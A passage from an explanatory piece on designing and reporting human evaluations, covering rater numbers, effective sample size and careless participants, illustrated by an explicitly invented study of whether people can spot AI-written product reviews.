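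These numbers come from simulations, and Pandita and colleagues have not collected new data to test them. At 120 raters per comment, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only about eight comments, too few to represent the variety of social media. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) used real ratings and found that, for the same budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

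The simulation also draws every answer separately, so it has no rater who is careless throughout. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for each rater's behaviour across items and finds that studies then need more raters. For one dataset of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

For a human baseline, the number of people matters as well as the number of answers, because answers from one person tend to resemble each other. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

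effective answers = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. Suppose a study collects 2,000 answers and ρ is 0.05. If 100 people give 20 answers each, the data give about as much information as 1,030 independent answers. If 20 people give 100 each, the equivalent is only about 340. On a test where attentive people do well, careless participants lower these figures further because they score badly on question after question, which raises ρ.

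### The same study, reported twice

The study below is invented. A typical report might read:

> One hundred people recruited online each read ten pairs of product reviews and chose the review in each pair that they thought AI had written. They were right 52.9% of the time, which does not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.07). People cannot tell AI reviews from human ones.

A full report of the same study might read:

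> The team recruited 100 US adults from an opt-in panel in March 2026, with no other filters. Participants earned $3 for about 15 minutes, with no bonus for accuracy. Each judged ten pairs of reviews, with one review by a person and one by a current AI model, in shuffled order. Two further pairs contained clumsy reviews from a much older model, as a positive control. The instructions forbade using AI and the page blocked copying, but participants could still have used AI on another device. After four of the pairs, participants were asked which of two products the reviews described. They answered 80% of these questions correctly, which suggests that about 40% of the answers were careless. The team had preregistered a rule to exclude anyone who answered any of these questions incorrectly, and a margin of five percentage points for treating accuracy as equivalent to chance. The rule excluded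 38 people. Reading a pair took about 50 seconds, but the excluded people spent a median of 9 seconds on each, compared with 52 seconds for the other 62. The 62 recognised the older model's reviews 95% of the time, compared with 51% for the excluded people.

| Participants included | Number | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 52.9% | 49.7% to 56.1% |
| Those who missed at most one reading question | 72 | 54.2% | 50.3% to 58.0% |
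| Those who missed none (the registered rule) | 62 | 54.8% | 50.6% to 59.0% |

> Seven of the 62 people scored at least eight out of ten. Guessing would produce three or four such scores, and the difference is too small to show that some people are especially skilled. The 90% confidence interval for the group's accuracy runs from 51.3% to 58.3%, so the team cannot treat it as equivalent to chance. Readers recognised the AI reviews slightly more often than they would have by guessing.

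The claim that people cannot tell was unjustified even with all 100 participants included, because the 90% confidence interval extends to about 55.6%, which is outside the margin. The extra information shows that the careless answers hid a small ability to tell, and that the exclusion rule didn't create it, since a looser rule gives nearly the same result.

The full report is also evidence against dismissing the original result as the work of lazy participants. The people who read the reviews could easily recognise the old model's writing, but they were still wrong about the current model 45% of the time, so they would get about one more pair right in 20 than someone who guessed.
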